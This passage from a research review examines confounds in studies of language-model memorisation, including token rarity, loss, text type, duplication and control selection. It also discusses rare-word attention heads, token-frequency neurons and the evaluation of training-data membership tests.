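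The frequencies also seem to come from the sample of 13,450 paragraphs, about 1.3 million tokens, rather than from the Pile. Stoehr and colleagues write only "our corpus", but 34,562 distinct tokens would fit a sample of that size. Each paragraph in the sample is unique, so a notice that occurs 40,000 times in the Pile is counted only once. A token in heavily repeated text can therefore be rare in the sample but quite common in the training data. Anyone matching paragraphs on rarity should take the counts from the training data, or some of the duplication will be mistaken for rarity.

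### Loss and the gradients

Comparisons of gradients are also problematic because well-predicted text gives small gradients, as the derivative of the loss showed earlier. Stoehr and colleagues themselves attribute the larger gradients of their non-memorised paragraphs to lower likelihood.

The gradient for a whole paragraph is an average over its tokens, so when the model predicts most tokens with near certainty, the few uncertain ones contribute most of the gradient. The baseball notice has an average loss of 0.259 over 50 tokens. Stoehr and colleagues do not give the individual probabilities, but 40 tokens at 98% and ten at 30% would produce almost exactly that average. The first 40 would then have a combined error of 0.8 (40 × 0.02) at the output, and the other ten a combined error of 7 (10 × 0.7). A fifth of the tokens would therefore account for about 90% of the error propagated back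 through the model.

In a non-memorised paragraph, the model's predictions are uncertain almost everywhere, so nearly every token contributes to the gradient. Comparing its gradient pattern with that of a memorised paragraph therefore partly compares different kinds of position. In the baseball notice, the uncertain tokens might be those that begin a new item in the list, where several continuations are plausible. If predictions at such positions depend more on the lower layers in any text, memorised paragraphs would show a larger share of their gradient in those layers even if the layers stored nothing about the paragraphs.

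This explanation is a conjecture. An easy test would be to compare gradients only at tokens to which the model gives about the same probability, whichever group the paragraph is in. If the lower layers still had a larger share of the gradient for memorised text, the difference in loss would no longer be a good explanation.

Loss also affects methods that don't use gradients. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* follows predictions from layer to layer, as Haviv and colleagues did. For both memorised and unmemorised sequences, the probability climbs slowly in the early layers and jumps in the later ones. Without the unmemorised sequences for comparison, the jump would have looked like the moment of recall. The remaining difference is that memorised tokens end up more probable, often by more than 0.5, but this is close to restating that the model predicts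 them well.

Loss and rarity are also related. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimates when in training a model learns each token, and finds that it learns frequent tokens early and rare ones substantially later. At any point in training, a control text with rarer words will therefore tend to have a higher loss. Matching texts on one property will remove part of the difference in the other, and a regression that includes both may not reliably separate their effects.

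### Which way rarity runs

Most of the evidence from other models suggests that memorised text contains fewer rare tokens than other text, at least when memorisation means exact reproduction. One might expect the opposite in GPT-Neo, because the head favours rare tokens, but Stoehr and colleagues do not report the average token rarity of their memorised and non-memorised paragraphs.

*A Comparative Analysis* plots the average token frequency of memorised and unmemorised sequences in several open model families. Unmemorised sequences tend to have rarer tokens, but the two groups overlap considerably. Among models in the same family trained on the same amount of data, larger ones also memorise sequences with rarer tokens, so the size of the difference depends on the model.

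*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed corpus study. It sorts 32-extractable sequences into three kinds, using the public list for Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. Recitation covers sequences with more than five copies in the Pile. Reconstruction covers repeating or counting patterns, such as a run of consecutive page numbers, that a model could complete without having seen them. Recollection covers everything else. By the paper's counts, recitation makes up about 84% of the 1.87 million sequences that the largest model memorised.

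Prashanth and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a language model had memorised a sequence. Among sequences with few copies and no simple pattern, the language model was more likely to have memorised those without rare tokens. They suggest that a rare token is harder to memorise because the language model gives it a low probability to begin with.

However, they describe computing these token frequencies over the continuation, the 32 tokens that the model has to produce. For the prompt, by contrast, they found that unpredictability made memorisation *more* likely, except for the repeating and counting patterns. They attribute this to an unusual prompt often occurring before only one continuation, so that it works as a unique index to it. This explanation is close to the rare-words conjecture, and it concerns the prefix, which the head in GPT-Neo also attends to. Unpredictability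 is not the same as rarity, but the result suggests that memorised texts could have unusual prefixes and ordinary continuations. Averaging over the whole paragraph might then hide both differences, so a careful study would match the two halves separately.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, sorted training sequences into three equal groups by the mean corpus frequency of their tokens. They kept the lengths equal but did not match topic or domain. They measured the loss of GPT-2 Small on 16 tokens after a 32-token prefix. With ordinary training, the loss was 32.40 for the group with the most frequent tokens, 31.89 for the middle group and 36.76 for the rare group. Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorise. The rare group did have the highest loss, but the middle group had the lowest, so loss did not rise steadily with rarity.

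It is also doubtful whether these numbers measure memorisation. Common words are easier to predict even in text the model has never seen, so the loss would differ between the groups without any memorisation. Zhang and Emami also designed a training method to strengthen memorisation, which gives more informative results. It mixes the usual objective with a sharpened one that rewards near-certain predictions on the training text. At a mixing weight of 0.8, the loss fell by 7.07 in the rare group and by 5.19 in the frequent group, but the rare group still had the higher loss.

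Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report scores by token frequency for Pythia 12B in *Beyond Frequency*. As average frequency rises from 0 to 8, in units they do not state, the score of memorised sequences falls from 0.80 to 0.71. The score of non-memorised sequences falls from 0.15 to 0.05 and then rises to 0.4. They infer that frequency matters much more for non-memorised text.

Zhang and colleagues score each text by the share of short token sequences in its true continuation that also appear in the model's output, and count the text as memorised if its score is above 0.5. They then plot the same score separately for memorised and unmemorised texts. If more frequent tokens lift a text's score from 0.4 to 0.6, the text moves into the memorised group, and neither curve shows the rise. The two curves therefore can't establish whether common tokens make memorisation more likely.

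The paper proposes that redundancy matters more than frequency, and it classes about 79% of memorised samples as low in redundancy. But its printed formula can only give values between 1 and 2, while the averages it reports are above 4. Until this discrepancy is resolved, redundancy is hard to use as a matching variable.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a clear result in the opposite direction. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could store, the documents with the rarest words were the most memorised. Of the twenty most memorised documents, 17 contained tokens from other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. Given a single token, the model could reproduce a whole sequence of Japanese words.

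Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how memorisation is measured. That study scores "unintended memorisation", which excludes what a model could predict from general patterns in the language. A Japanese sentence in an English corpus is almost impossible to predict this way, so nearly all the information the model has stored about it counts. Prashanth and colleagues mention a similar result for machine translation, where rare tokens were associated with counterfactual memorisation, the improvement on a text that comes from training on it. Extraction, by contrast, only requires the final prediction to be right. A text of common words is easier to predict to begin with, so it needs less improvement from training. The results in *Memory Dial* are consistent with this difference between the measures, since the rare group had both the larger gain and the higher final loss.

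Localisation studies mostly select their texts by extraction, so the tokens in their memorised groups may be more common than those in their controls, at least in the continuation. For a head that favours rare tokens, matching the groups would then make the estimated effect of memorisation larger (third row of the table above). Without knowing how rare the tokens in each group are, we cannot tell whether the 2024 comparison overstates or understates the role of head 2.

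### Text type

Differences in text type are easier to establish. *A Comparative Analysis* reports that code, mathematics and other strictly formatted text make up 74.3% of the sequences that Pythia 12B memorised, and free-form prose only 8.6%. Prashanth and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size had memorised a greater proportion of code than of natural language, even among sequences with few copies and no simple pattern. The imbalance depends on the model and its training data. Strictly formatted text makes up 43.9% of the sequences that OLMo2 13B memorised, so a control set that suits one model may not suit another.

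Text type matters because the top 20% of heads for one domain have little in common with those for another. *A Comparative Analysis* ranks the heads by replacing one at a time with the average of the others in its layer. It measures overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. In Pythia 12B, two sequences from the same domain overlap by 68% on average, which means they share roughly four in five of their top heads. Two different domains overlap by only 15%, or about one in four top heads. Two random selections would overlap by 11%, or one in five.

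So for this model, the list of important heads depends mostly on the type of text tested. A study whose memorised texts are mostly web boilerplate and whose controls are mostly prose could easily pick out heads that process boilerplate. The experiment does not show that this happens, because it ranks heads only on memorised sequences. Testing it would also require ranking heads on *unmemorised* HTML, to see whether the same heads rank highest.

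As printed, the importance score counts the tokens that stay the same after a head is removed, so a high score would mark an unimportant head, the opposite of the stated meaning. The overlaps are informative only if the formula is a misprint and the actual calculation counted the tokens that changed.

### The limits of matching

Rarity and text type are fixed before training begins, so matching on them is fairly uncontroversial. Matching on duplication is harder because duplication is a cause of memorisation. A model has memorised the baseball notice largely because it saw the notice so often. Comparing the notice with a non-memorised text that was duplicated equally often changes the question from how memorised text differs from other text to how it differs from text that the model saw just as often but did not memorise.

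Comparing recited text with unrecited text that has the same number of copies in the training data makes it easier to find components specific to recitation, because it rules out components that merely respond to familiar text. But if repeated exposure stores text gradually, the unrecited text may be partly stored in the same component as the recited text, and the difference between them would then understate that component's role.

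A model may memorise one text but not another with the same number of copies, and whatever explains the difference is another confounder. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested one possible explanation, intrinsic dimension, which is a geometric estimate of a text's complexity based on how the internal representations of its tokens are spread out. A passage from a privacy policy scored 2.08, and a travel description of hippos, crocodiles and a lakeside town scored 9.07. Arnold computed the scores with BERT, a separate model, so they could not simply reflect what the tested models had memorised.

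He then compared GPT-Neo models of four sizes on texts of equal length, grouped by duplication count. With fewer than ten copies, all four models memorised complex texts less often than simple ones. Between 10 and 100 copies, this pattern was weaker in the larger models, while in the small models memorisation rose slightly with complexity. Above 100 copies, complexity made almost no difference.

Arnold's results are relevant to the 2024 study because GPT-Neo 125M is the smallest member of that family. If memorised texts and controls were matched only on duplication, the memorised texts would probably be simpler at low duplication counts and, if anything, more complex at medium counts. A component that responds to complexity could then appear to favour memorised text in one range and non-memorised text in another.

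Loss is harder to match on than duplication, because memorisation itself lowers it. If researchers look for non-memorised paragraphs with a loss as low as the baseball notice's, many will be texts that the model almost memorised, getting only a token or two wrong. The comparison would then be between memorised and nearly memorised text. It is safer to match texts on how predictable they are to a model that never trained on them, much as Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 as a baseline.

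Statistical adjustment has the same weakness. Prashanth and colleagues found that beyond five copies, further duplication hardly affected the chance of memorisation, which is surprising given the steady rise that Carlini and colleagues report. But Prashanth and colleagues' classifier also used perplexity, which repetition lowers. The small weight on duplication may only mean that extra copies act mainly by making the text more predictable.

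Matching also requires suitable controls, which may be scarce at very high duplication counts, especially for large models, because they memorise more. Some exist, since Prashanth and colleagues compared the perplexity of memorised and non-memorised sequences with many copies, but they do not report how many non-memorised sequences there were at each count. This should be easy to find out for GPT-Neo 125M, because Stoehr and colleagues worked from data that included the duplication count of every paragraph. If the most repeated memorised paragraphs had no non-memorised match, researchers would have to leave them out, and the result would apply only to less repeated text.

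Two prefixes can have the same mean token rarity even if one consists of moderately unusual words throughout and the other of plain words plus a single rare surname. A head that attends mostly to the rarest token will behave very differently on the two. For such a head, it is better to match prefixes on the rarity of their few rarest tokens than on the mean.

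## Attention heads and neurons that respond to rare tokens in general

Research on topics other than memorisation has also found attention heads that pick out rare tokens. The clearest case comes from work on machine translation, five years before Stoehr and colleagues described head 2 of layer 1 in GPT-Neo.

### A rare-word head in translation models

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained transformers to translate English into Russian, German and French. They concentrated on the encoder, which processes the English sentence before the decoder produces the translation. The encoder had six layers of eight heads, which, unlike the heads in GPT-Neo, can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

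To measure how much each head mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the word the model ranks highest and works backwards, dividing that score among the neurons that produced it. If a neuron *v* adds up inputs *u* with weights $W_{u,v}$, each input receives a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}$$

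An input that contributes 3 to a sum of 4 receives three quarters of the relevance. A head's relevance is its neurons' combined share of the layer's total relevance, averaged over the words the model generated for a development set (text kept apart from the training data).

In all four models they tested, one head in the first layer was far more relevant than the other seven, and it pointed to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the model trained on film and television subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the models trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, it pointed to one of the two rarest in more than 50%. (These figures leave out sentences whose rarest token is among the 500 most frequent.)

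Relative to chance, the preference for rare tokens was stronger in WMT, despite the lower figure. WMT sentences average 24 tokens and subtitles 8, so a head that picked tokens at random would pick one of the two rarest about 8% of the time in WMT and 25% of the time in subtitles. The WMT heads picked them at least six times as often as chance, and the subtitle head about three times as often.

Voita and colleagues also noticed that this head spread its attention more widely than other important heads, which usually put most of their weight on a single token. A head that attends most to the rarest token but also to several others would fit the "bag of rare words" that Stoehr and colleagues suggested, although this model was translating and had no stored paragraph to retrieve.

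The relevance scores are relative to the layer, so they cannot show whether the rare-word head matters more than heads higher up, and they are calculated without altering any heads. Pruning partly addresses both weaknesses. Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training the encoder with a penalty for gates that were likely to stay open, so that training closed the gates of the least useful heads. On English–Russian WMT text, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, by only 0.15 points. On subtitles, keeping four heads was enough to stay within 0.25 points.

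When 17 heads remained, the subtitle model still had heads for every function that Voita and colleagues had identified, including attention to rare words. But they report that the last heads to be pruned were those that attend to neighbouring words or follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. So the rare-word head was useful enough to remain after two thirds of the heads were pruned, but it was probably less important than its relevance score suggests. The encoder also kept learning during pruning, and some functions moved to other heads, so the head that attends to rare words in the pruned model may not be the original one.

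### Why training favours uncommon tokens

A common word can tell a model very little about what comes next. Suppose that a token *t* occurs in a share $P(t)$ of all contexts. By Bayes' rule, its presence can raise the probability of a continuation *y* only by a limited factor:

$$\frac{P(y \mid t)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(t \mid y)}{P(t)} \le \frac{1}{P(t)}$$

If "the" occurs in 95% of contexts, seeing it cannot make any continuation more than about 5% likelier. If "wicket" occurs in 0.1% of contexts, seeing it could make "umpire" up to a thousand times likelier. Rarity sets only the upper limit, because an equally rare misspelling may turn up equally often in every kind of text and so not help predict what comes next.

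In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically how attention develops in a single-layer transformer as it learns to predict the next token. In their model of the training data, the next token determines which tokens can appear in the context and how often. They call a context token "distinct" if it occurs with only one next token and "common" if it occurs with several.

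Training provably raises the attention score of distinct tokens. If the data contain a single common token, meaning one that occurs before many different continuations, its score falls; with several common tokens, the result holds only under further conditions. This happens because attention to a common token makes the contexts for different continuations look alike, while attention to a distinct token helps the model tell them apart.

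Distinct tokens are usually uncommon, but the theory does not favour the rarest ones. Among the distinct tokens for one continuation, those that occur with it most often gain the most attention. If $a_l$ is the share of attention that goes to the leading token *l*, and $a_{l'}$ the share that goes to another distinct token, then

$$\left(\frac{a_l(\tau)}{a_{l'}(\tau)}\right)^2 - 1 = \left[\left(\frac{a_l(0)}{a_{l'}(0)}\right)^2 - 1\right]\chi(\tau)$$

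where $\tau$ is training time and $\chi$ is a growth factor that starts at 1. Suppose that "wicket" occurs three times as often as "googly" in contexts that lead to "umpire", and that neither occurs anywhere else. "Wicket" then starts with three times as much attention, and by the time $\chi$ reaches 4 it has about 5.7 times as much. Later the growth slows so much that the attention pattern almost freezes, usually before one token has taken everything.

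So the theory predicts attention to words that are rare overall but recur before a particular continuation. A surname that appears only once in the corpus would receive less attention. One could check this for the GPT-Neo head by comparing its attention to two equally rare tokens, only one of which helps predict what follows.

The theory is relevant to memorisation because its model comes to favour distinct tokens even though the training data contain no passages to memorise. The context tokens are drawn at random and the model has no information about their order, so it can learn which tokens go with which continuation but cannot learn a text.

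The theory relies on strong assumptions, including very long sequences and an output layer that learns much faster than the attention layer. Tian and colleagues confirmed its predictions in a simulation with 30 tokens and two possible continuations. They also trained models with one and three layers on Wikipedia text, and found that attention in the lowest layer concentrated on a few tokens and then stopped changing. This is consistent with the theory, but attention could concentrate on any kind of token. They analysed only plain gradient descent. With Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models, the simulated model attended to different subsets of the distinct tokens depending on the learning rate.

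Huang and colleagues cite this theory to interpret one of their own results. They found that in memorised sequences with no clear grammatical structure, the memorised tokens depended on more of the prefix, particularly on relatively rare tokens. They point out that transformers not trained on the sequence also attend to rare tokens. *Scan and Snap* supports this only in part, since it concerns distinct tokens in a one-layer model. The translation heads are better evidence because they come from trained models with several layers, and Voita and colleagues scored them on text outside the training data.

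### Neurons that affect rare tokens in the output

The heads in GPT-Neo and the translation models respond to rare tokens in the input. Other researchers have found neurons in the last feed-forward block that change how likely the model is to produce a rare token.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons that move a model's output towards or away from the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency in the corpus regardless of context. A model that is unsure what comes next tends to fall back on this distribution. They computed it from the Pile for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and turned it into a direction in the space of token scores:

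$$v_i = \log p_i - \mathrm{mean}(\log p)$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of token *i*. Adding a multiple of *v* to the scores makes common tokens more likely, and subtracting it makes rare ones more likely. For example, if a neuron subtracts 0.1 times *v*, the probability of a token relative to one that is a hundred times more common rises by a factor of $100^{0.1}$, or about 1.6.

Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons using mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference sample. They measured the absolute change in loss, then measured it again after restoring the scores along the token-frequency direction *v* to their original value. If most of the change disappears, the neuron acts mainly through token frequency. Several neurons in the last layer passed this test, and removing them substantially changed the distance between the model's output and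 the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues also report such neurons in GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

Neuron 417 in layer 23 moves the output towards the unigram distribution and makes the model less confident. Ablating it therefore lowers the loss on tokens that the model already predicts correctly. Surprisingly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so moving its output towards the true frequencies gives rare tokens more weight.

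A token-frequency neuron could easily be mistaken for a memorisation neuron, because models are unusually confident on memorised text. Stolfo and colleagues found that token-frequency neurons also affected the model's uncertainty more than random neurons did when it continued a sequence that had appeared earlier in the same prompt, where models are also confident. Comparing memorised with non-memorised text might therefore pick out such a neuron because of the model's confidence or the rarity of the output tokens, even if the neuron stores nothing about any passage.

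Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, used the same kind of ablation to study rare tokens. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 models with 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters on a 25,088-token sample of web text. They kept only correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary, and ranked the neurons in the last feed-forward block by the average absolute change in loss from ablating each one.

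In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, about 11% of the neurons followed a power law, meaning that a neuron's effect fell in proportion to a fixed power of its rank. The top 1.7% had larger effects than this law predicts, and Liu and colleagues call them the plateau. The remaining 87% had hardly any effect. The plateau was absent early in training and developed gradually.

Ranking neurons on rare tokens alone cannot show that the top ones specialise in them, because they might matter just as much for common tokens. Four months later, in *Distributed Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li added a comparison with common tokens and extended the work to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The ranking for rare tokens again had a plateau of about 1% of neurons, while the ranking for common tokens had none. This is better evidence of specialisation, but it compares only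 the shapes of the two rankings, and the same neurons could still be at the top of both.

The two papers also define rarity differently. The second counts a token as rare if its frequency is below the 15th percentile, after excluding the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. Some tokens that were rare in the first paper are therefore common in the second. Liu and colleagues report that the pattern held at several thresholds. Both papers score neurons by the absolute change in loss, which does not distinguish neurons that help predict rare tokens from neurons that hinder it.

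*Distributed Specialization* concludes that rare tokens reach these neurons through ordinary attention, without heads reserved for them. The test covered only the last two layers, so this does not contradict the existence of rare-word heads in the first and second layers of the translation models and GPT-Neo.

### Used in recall or dedicated to recall

A head can come to favour rare tokens for reasons other than memorisation, so the preference of head 2 in GPT-Neo for rare tokens is weak evidence that it has a special role in memorisation. But a head that arose for general reasons could still be essential for reproducing the baseball notice, just as a translation model's rare-word head could be essential for translating a sentence that was not in its training data.

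A component is *used in recall* if removing it makes the model worse at continuing memorised text, and *dedicated to recall* if removing it also does little or no harm on other text with equally rare tokens. Attention patterns cannot establish either property, so testing for both requires the ablation test with rarity-matched controls.

Removing a head can lower the correct token's score (logit) by the same amount on two texts but change its probability by very different amounts. If the score falls by 1, a probability of 98% falls to about 95%, while a probability of 30% falls to about 14%. Measuring probability therefore makes the head's effect look much smaller on the text that the model was sure of, which is usually the memorised one. It is fairer to measure how much the original top token's lead in score over the runner-up shrinks. This also works for the controls, where the top token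 is often not the correct one.

The table gives invented results for such a test.

| Role of the head | Loss of lead, memorised text | Loss of lead, rarity-matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Not used in recall | 0 | 0.3 |
| General, equally useful for recall | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| General, but recall depends on it more | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Dedicated to recall | 1.2 | 0 |

As the third row shows, a difference between memorised text and matched controls would not be enough to call a head dedicated. The rare-words conjecture would predict this row if the head collected distinctive words from every text and only the later neurons were specific to the baseball notice. To support calling the head dedicated, the effect on the controls would have to be close to zero.

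Because Stoehr and colleagues did not remove the head, their results are compatible with every row of the table.

Another way to tell whether a head is dedicated to a memorised passage or responds to rare tokens in general is to compare the saved intermediate versions of the Pythia models. If a head already favours rare tokens before the model can recite the passage, and treats the passage in much the same way afterwards, then learning the passage must have changed something else. Huang and colleagues' experiment with frozen attention heads shows that this can happen. A head would be a much better candidate for a dedicated one if it started to attend more to the passage's rare tokens just as the model began to recite the passage, while its attention on the controls stayed the same.

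## What tests for training-data membership show about badly matched controls

A membership test estimates whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most tests use the model's loss, because a model tends to predict its training text better than comparable new text.

Researchers evaluate a membership test by running it on texts from the training data (members) and on other texts (non-members). The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Localisation studies also compare losses or internal values on two sets of texts, so badly matched controls can mislead them too. Several groups have measured the size of the resulting error in membership tests.

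The analogy is limited because a membership signal can be entirely spurious, whereas a model that recites the baseball notice has certainly stored something. A bad control can only mislead researchers about where it is stored. Researchers can also randomise which texts go into the training data, but not which of those texts the model memorises.

### Non-members from a later date

Few developers set aside a random sample of their data for later testing, so researchers have usually collected non-members from the same sources after the model's training cutoff. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) surveyed this practice in *SoK*. They also trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members by how often each word appears in a text, without using the language model. The table compares its AUC with that of published tests that do use the model.

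| Dataset | Published test | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on events (WikiMIA) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Copyrighted books (BookMIA) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

In WikiMIA, the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from 2023 onwards, so the years mentioned in a text can reveal which group it belongs to. Using only the latest date in each text, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, identified 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published test, which had access to a model, identified 43.2% at the same false-positive rate.

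The researchers who collected the Gutenberg books made sure that members and non-members had similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910, but the two groups still differed in other ways. Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to the start and end of each book, and the word classifier detected the change. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC fell only to 0.89, because the books released online later contained fewer old spellings and racial slurs.

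Groups can also match on average and still differ at the extremes. The members and non-members selected for LAION-MI, a dataset of image captions, were hard for a classifier to tell apart on average. But by looking for rare words and phrases typical of members, Das and colleagues identified 8.9% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best published test. Such differences could also affect localisation, where some attribution scores depend on extremes, such as the largest gradient in a weight matrix.

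A word classifier could check, with little compute, whether the memorised and control paragraphs in a localisation study differ in wording, but it could not show whether any particular model component responds to those differences.

### Scores after a random split

The Pile has a randomly selected test set, which gives a much fairer comparison. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, used it to evaluate five membership tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. No test had an AUC above 0.6, except on code from GitHub. On a sample of the whole Pile, the largest model's loss gave an AUC of 0.513, and the best test gave 0.558.

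Meeus and colleagues repeated the evaluation with newer tests and got similar results. The test that had scored 0.74 on WikiMIA scored 0.515 on randomly split Wikipedia text. Part of that drop could be due to the model, since the earlier score was for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and the later one for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The comparison on academic papers is closer because both scores are for OpenLLaMA models. The published test had an AUC of 0.68 on papers from a wide range of dates. When Meeus and colleagues took members from the last month before the training cutoff and non-members from the month after it, four versions of the test scored between 0.51 and 0.52.

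Even a random split can mislead if researchers use only one. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports that the test that had done well on WikiMIA had AUCs between 0.4 and 0.7 on different random subsets of the Pile. Stoehr and colleagues compared 50 memorised paragraphs with 50 others, so their comparison would be worth repeating with many different draws.

Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can reintroduce a mismatch between members and non-members. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out Wikipedia text also occur in the training data, as do 76.9% of those in a held-out GitHub text. They therefore made a stricter set by dropping held-out texts with more than 20% overlap, but texts with so little overlap are unusual for their source. On this stricter set, the word classifier of Meeus and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.78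 for medical papers and 0.86 for GitHub, compared with about 0.5 on the original random split.

Localisation studies select their controls in a similar way. Stoehr and colleagues kept as controls only paragraphs on which the model got at most ten tokens right. This makes the controls less likely to be partly memorised, but it may also leave mostly paragraphs that are hard to predict for other reasons.

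Meeus and colleagues evaluated one test that is especially close to localisation, because it trains a classifier on the model's internal activations. They applied it to artificial sequences that the developers of CroissantLLM, a French–English model, had inserted into its training data. For sequences repeated 1,000 times, the model's loss gave an AUC of 0.59, comparing its loss with that of another model gave 0.70, and the activation classifier gave 0.48. The model had therefore retained some trace of the sequences, but the classifier did not find it. The activations may still contain a trace, since the classifier was trained on a fine-tuned copy of the model and may have learned features specific to fine-tuning.

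### Sentences with known copy counts

A membership label doesn't show how often a text appears in the training data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, replaced the yes-or-no label with a count. The training data of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models is public, and a searchable index gives the number of times a sentence occurs verbatim in each collection. The counts are minimums because they leave out copies with different punctuation or line breaks.

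The main test used 162 sentences, each 10 to 16 words long, from the middle of six well-known novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The non-members were mostly copies of such sentences with one word replaced by a near-synonym and checked to be absent from the OLMo-2 data. Using the smallest OLMo-2 model's loss to separate members from non-members gave an AUC of 0.60.

If this reflected memory, sentences with more copies should have been easier to identify. The AUC was 0.66 for members with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. These differences are within the margin of error, but the AUC did not rise with the number of copies. Twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83 against their edited versions. When Nik Khah compared the same lines with newly written modern sentences, the score was 0.94. Twelve lines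 are too few for precise estimates, but changing only the controls raised the score by about 0.11.

To remove differences between sentences altogether, Nik Khah ran the same sentence through an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. The two training collections contain quite different numbers of copies. In an early sample, a typical *Moby Dick* sentence occurred about 100 times in the OLMo-2 data and about ten times in the Pile. For each sentence *s*, the comparison uses two differences:

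$$\Delta L(s) = L_{\text{OLMo}}(s) - L_{\text{Pythia}}(s), \qquad \Delta C(s) = \log\frac{1 + c_{\text{OLMo}}(s)}{1 + c_{\text{Pile}}(s)}$$

Here *L* is the average loss per token and *c* is the number of copies. If exposure lowers loss, $\Delta L$ should fall as $\Delta C$ rises.

With each novel as a single point, the rank correlation for the models with about seven billion parameters was strong, at −0.94. But it rests on only six points, and whole books can differ for reasons other than exposure. An OLMo-2 model might predict Melville's prose better than a Pythia model does because of what else is in its training data. Since that data also contains many more copies of *Moby Dick*, the difference would look like an effect of exposure.

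Nik Khah therefore compared each sentence only with others from the same book by subtracting the book's average from both differences. Across 747 sentences, the correlation fell to −0.084, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016) but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. For the models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it was −0.065 (*p* = 0.067).

A small effect of exposure probably remains at ordinary copy counts. The result covers only literary sentences, and models larger than 13 billion parameters may retain more. It also concerns small changes in loss, so it does not conflict with Carlini and colleagues' finding that repetition makes exact recitation more likely. As with the six novels, a component in a localisation study could seem to track duplication when it tracks the source of the text. Comparing paragraphs only within the same website or book would remove much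 of that problem.

### What a one-word edit measures

An edited copy seems like an ideal control because it has the same author, subject and length as the original, and nearly all the same words. Nik Khah tested this with the 92 members that had an edited copy.

At every model size, the original had a lower loss than its edit in 92 to 100% of pairs. The median gap was about 0.4 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Over a 15-token sentence this adds up to 6 nats, which makes the original about 400 times as probable as the edit.

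If memorisation caused the gap in likelihood between the original text and an edited version, the gap should grow with the number of copies of the original in the training data, which does not contain the edit. In the OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, the gap did not grow between 1 and 999 copies. Nik Khah concludes that the gap reflects how well the word fits. For example, Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and a model that has learned English well will assign "rather a week" a lower probability whether or not it has memorised the novel.

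The evidence is less clear for the 13-billion-parameter model. Its gap rose from 0.332 nats for originals with 1 to 9 copies to 0.568 for those with 100 to 999. The margins of error overlap, so the rise may be due to chance. Even if memory caused all of it, more than half of the larger gap was already present in sentences with fewer than 10 copies. For the famous lines, the gap grew from 0.550 in the smallest model to 0.932 in the largest, plausibly because larger models memorise more.

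In an appendix, Nik Khah reports a comparison with unedited sentences that also suggests word choice matters. Thirteen of the non-members were original sentences from the novels with no exact match in the OLMo-2 data. Their median loss in the smallest model was 3.64 nats per token, compared with 4.23 for the members and 4.50 for the edited sentences. The members had a lower median loss than the edited controls, which contained an unnatural word, but not than the unedited ones. Thirteen sentences are too few to settle the matter, and they may have been in the training data with different punctuation.

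This is a problem for localisation studies that use a perturbed copy of a memorised text as the control, as Stoehr and colleagues did in their patching experiment. They drew each new token at random from the vocabulary, which is a cruder edit than substituting a near-synonym. Most tokens are rare and would be out of place in any given sentence. A head that favours rare tokens would probably attend to the new token in any paragraph, memorised or not, and components that handle surprising words would also respond to it. Patching between the two versions could then pick out these components even if they have nothing to do with recitation.

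A remedy is to make the same kind of edit to non-memorised texts and subtract the effect:

$$D = \big[A(x_M) - A(\tilde{x}_M)\big] - \big[A(x_N) - A(\tilde{x}_N)\big]$$

Here *A* is a component's attribution score, $x_M$ and $x_N$ are a memorised and a non-memorised text, and the tilde marks the edited copy. A component that only responds to out-of-place words should score about zero if the edits are equally jarring in both texts. Researchers could check this condition with a model that has trained on neither text. Some membership tests already perturb both members and non-members, and one of them did no better than chance on the random split of the Pile.

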